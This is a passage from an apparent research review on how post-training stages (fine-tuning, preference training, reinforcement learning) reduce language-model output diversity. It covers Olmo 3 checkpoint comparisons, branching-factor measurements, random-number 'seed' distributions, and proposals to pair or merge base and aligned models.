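The judges agreed only weakly about diversity, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.24 for content and 0.17 for format, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Four judges and 20 prompts give at most 80 votes per question and dataset. Even if all 80 were independent, the 95% interval around the 58.4% for content on WildChat would run from about 48% to 69%, so it would include an even split. The interval around the 77.1% on *NoveltyBench* stays above 50% even if each prompt counts as a single vote.

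## Comparisons of training stages

BACo's tests paired a base model with a finished assistant, but some developers also publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved during or between training stages. Comparing checkpoints shows which stages remove variety from the model's output, and therefore which two versions might work best together.

### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints of 7-billion-parameter models from the open Olmo 3 family. All of them come from one base model, by three training routes.

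The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their developers fine-tuned them on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

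Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They removed any written reasoning and compared the final answers on four measures: the variety of word sequences, the dissimilarity of embeddings, the Vendi score, and a classifier's judgement of whether answers contradict or imply one another. The table shows the average change in embedding dissimilarity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

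| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think models lost most of their diversity in fine-tuning, and the later stages changed little. The Instruct models lost less in fine-tuning and much more in preference training. Both ended with about a third of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data, since two similar teachers supply a narrow range of answers. Preference training has little effect on diversity when a model's answers are already alike.

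The developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model, so the comparison doesn't show how the broader data would have affected the base model directly. Diversity had already dropped to 38% of the base level in the Think model, and it rose to 62% after training on the broader data. Further training can therefore restore some diversity, which fits the explanation.

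On story prompts, the Think model's outputs became less diverse in meaning but more varied in wording. Their embedding dissimilarity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while their score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Base models often repeat themselves, which may partly explain the low score of 0.23. Even so, a switching scheme that only varies the phrasing would add a kind of diversity the aligned model already has.

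On PRISM, a set of prompts on contested topics, the Think model's embedding dissimilarity fell by 78%, but its answers were still classified as contradicting one another more often than agreeing, unlike the Instruct model's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or inconsistency.

### Weights, format and single tokens

The Think models might give similar answers because they first write similar reasoning. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems, but diversity hardly changed. On stories, it rose by 0.046, compared with the 0.34 lost in training. They conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the model's weights and not from the chain-of-thought format.

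The test removed only the reasoning, so other parts of the format could still contribute, such as the chat template, which narrowed the answers of other aligned models in Yun and colleagues' experiments. Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes at generation time cannot solve the problem alone. Their experiment supports this for a model that keeps its own weights throughout, but they did not test a handoff, which brings in the base model's weights.

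A loss of diversity caused by changes to the weights can still appear at only some tokens. The model uses the same weights at every position, but the effect of changing them depends on how widely the base model spread its probability there. The model gives each token a score before computing probabilities, and adding 3 to a score multiplies that token's odds by about 20. If training adds 3 to the score of one plausible token at every position, then where the base model had four equally likely tokens, that token's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.87 and the effective number of choices falls from 4 to 1.7. The effective number of choices falls only from 1.01 to 1.00 where the base model already gave the token a probability of 0.999.

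If alignment reduces variety mainly at the open choices, letting the base model make only those choices would recover most of it. The Olmo 3 results can't confirm that alignment works this way because they compare finished answers, and a slight narrowing at hundreds of words could produce the same results.

### Variety among correct answers

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. The share of the drop that remained was 83% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of coding problems. A router that restored all of the base model's diversity in code would therefore mostly restore incorrect programs.

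The variety that remains among correct answers can be useful. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning each got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and majority voting over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, partly because training had changed them so little. This diversity doesn't necessarily make them ideal partners for an aligned model. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, whereas the finished Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of such comparisons. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models scored 50% to 61%, and the base model scored 56%.

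### Branching factor by stage

Yang and colleagues used story prompts to measure the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens per step, at successive stages of training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, cutting it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. Overall, the larger model kept about 60% of its branching factor, while the smaller one kept less than half.

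In a separate set of published checkpoints, from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after fine-tuning. Two common kinds of preference training, one that trains directly on pairs of answers and one that uses a reward model, then each lowered it to about 2.17. A third kind, which repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers, lowered it less. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh answers expose the model to options that a fixed set of pairs leaves out.

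No single training stage accounts for the loss of diversity in every model, so checkpoints that are fine-tuned but not preference-trained can differ in how diverse their outputs are. Outputs from a checkpoint with a high branching factor may also differ more in wording than in ideas.

### How random answers settle

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied 15 requests for a random number, including a die roll and an even number up to 20. These are about the simplest open-ended requests, because the whole answer may be one or two tokens. They tested four checkpoints each of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, from the base model to the finished assistant. They started the model's reply with one of 100 openings, from "Here is the random integer:" to "Aye aye captain! Thar number be:", and collected 2,000 valid answers after each.

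The base models' preferences depended on the opening. When asked for a digit, a base model might favour 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, all the openings led to nearly the same distribution, which closely matched one that the base model had produced after a particular opening. Samanta and colleagues call that base-model distribution the seed, after the seed from which a crystal grows.

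Later training mostly sharpened the same preferences. The researchers took the numbers that made up the top 90% of the seed's probability and tracked their share of the probability at each stage. By the end, that share was about 43% higher than in the base model for OLMo 2 and 28% higher for Tulu 3. The exception was the task of picking a number from 1 to 500, where the share did not rise, possibly because the range is too large for this measure. For colours and one-word metaphors about time, none of the openings revealed a seed, so the researchers used the fine-tuned model's average distribution instead. Later training again concentrated probability on that distribution's leading answers.

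Seeds also matched across model families: after a suitable opening, one base model could produce a distribution close to that of the other family's fine-tuned model. This is weaker than a prediction because, in both tests, Samanta and colleagues chose the seed by comparing the base model's distributions with the fine-tuned model's answers. They already knew the outcome, and the closest of 100 candidates will often look like a good match. They leave it to future work to identify the seed before fine-tuning. The two families are also related, since the Allen Institute for AI developed both and adapted Tulu 3's training recipe for OLMo 2.

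Much of a base model's variety comes from differences between openings, which is the important result for a switching scheme. BACo's aligned model writes the first token and most of the confident words, so many answers to a prompt start alike. The base model then draws from only one of its many distributions, which may strongly favour one number. If the shared opening produces the seed, both models will favour the same numbers, and switching between them will weaken that preference but not remove it. Starting each answer differently might reach more of the base model's range, but it would do little for a fine-tuned model, whose choice of number barely depends on the opening. If seeds are shared across families, using a base model from another family might not help much either.

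### Partly aligned models as partners

Wang and colleagues propose pairing checkpoints from partway through alignment, arguing that the base model and the finished assistant are the easiest versions to obtain but unlikely to give the best trade-off. One model in the pair would still need to have kept its output diversity, since using BACo to pair two finished assistants produced almost no gain in their control test.

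The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 is a possible alternative to the base model as the switching partner. It still has 85% of its base model's branching factor and has already learned to answer requests, so it might add variety with fewer broken answers. The fine-tuned Think model would probably be a poor choice because it has lost 62% of its semantic diversity. Fine-tuned models are usually more confident than base models, so any fine-tuned partner would also need a higher threshold.

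No one appears to have published a trial of token-by-token switching between such checkpoints. In the nearest experiment, a single checkpoint wrote each answer. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints while training Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, and divided 64 attempts at each mathematics problem among them. Compared with taking all 64 from the last checkpoint, this raised the share of problems solved at least once by 19 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 4 on AIME 2025. The checkpoints evidently had different strengths, but the researchers scored only correctness.

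Other researchers blend the weights, which produces a single model that needs no router. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging early and late fine-tuning checkpoints improved accuracy on mathematics, both for single attempts and for the best of several. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes creating partly aligned models when no checkpoints are available, by interpolating between the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. This method requires no further training, but the experiments measured accuracy and calibration, not diversity.

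Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, measured the diversity of models that combine the lower layers of an aligned model with the upper layers of its base model. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. At almost every split point, the merged model's output was more semantically diverse than the aligned model's, and in most settings merging gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than changing the temperature. However, they measured quality only on translation and summarisation, where variety in meaning is often a fault. The Qwen results are also hard to interpret, because without a chat template the aligned model scored below its base model.

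Sumita and colleagues' merged models apply the same mixture at every token, so comparing one with BACo at equal quality would show whether choosing where to use each model justifies running two. A merged model could also be paired with the assistant in BACo. To test Wang and colleagues' proposal directly, researchers could keep the finished assistant fixed and pair it in turn with the base model, a fine-tuned checkpoint and a merged model. They could adjust the threshold for each pair until the answers are equally good, then count the distinct ideas.
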